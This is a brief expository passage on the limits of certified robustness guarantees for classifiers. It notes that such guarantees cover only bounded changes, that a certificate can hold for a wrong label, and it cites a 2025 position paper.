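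All these guarantees cover only changes within a stated distance, which may have little to do with what a real attacker can do. For example, a guarantee for changes of up to three words does not cover a spammer who rewrites the whole message. A certificate can also hold for a wrong label, since it proves only that the label will stay the same. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.
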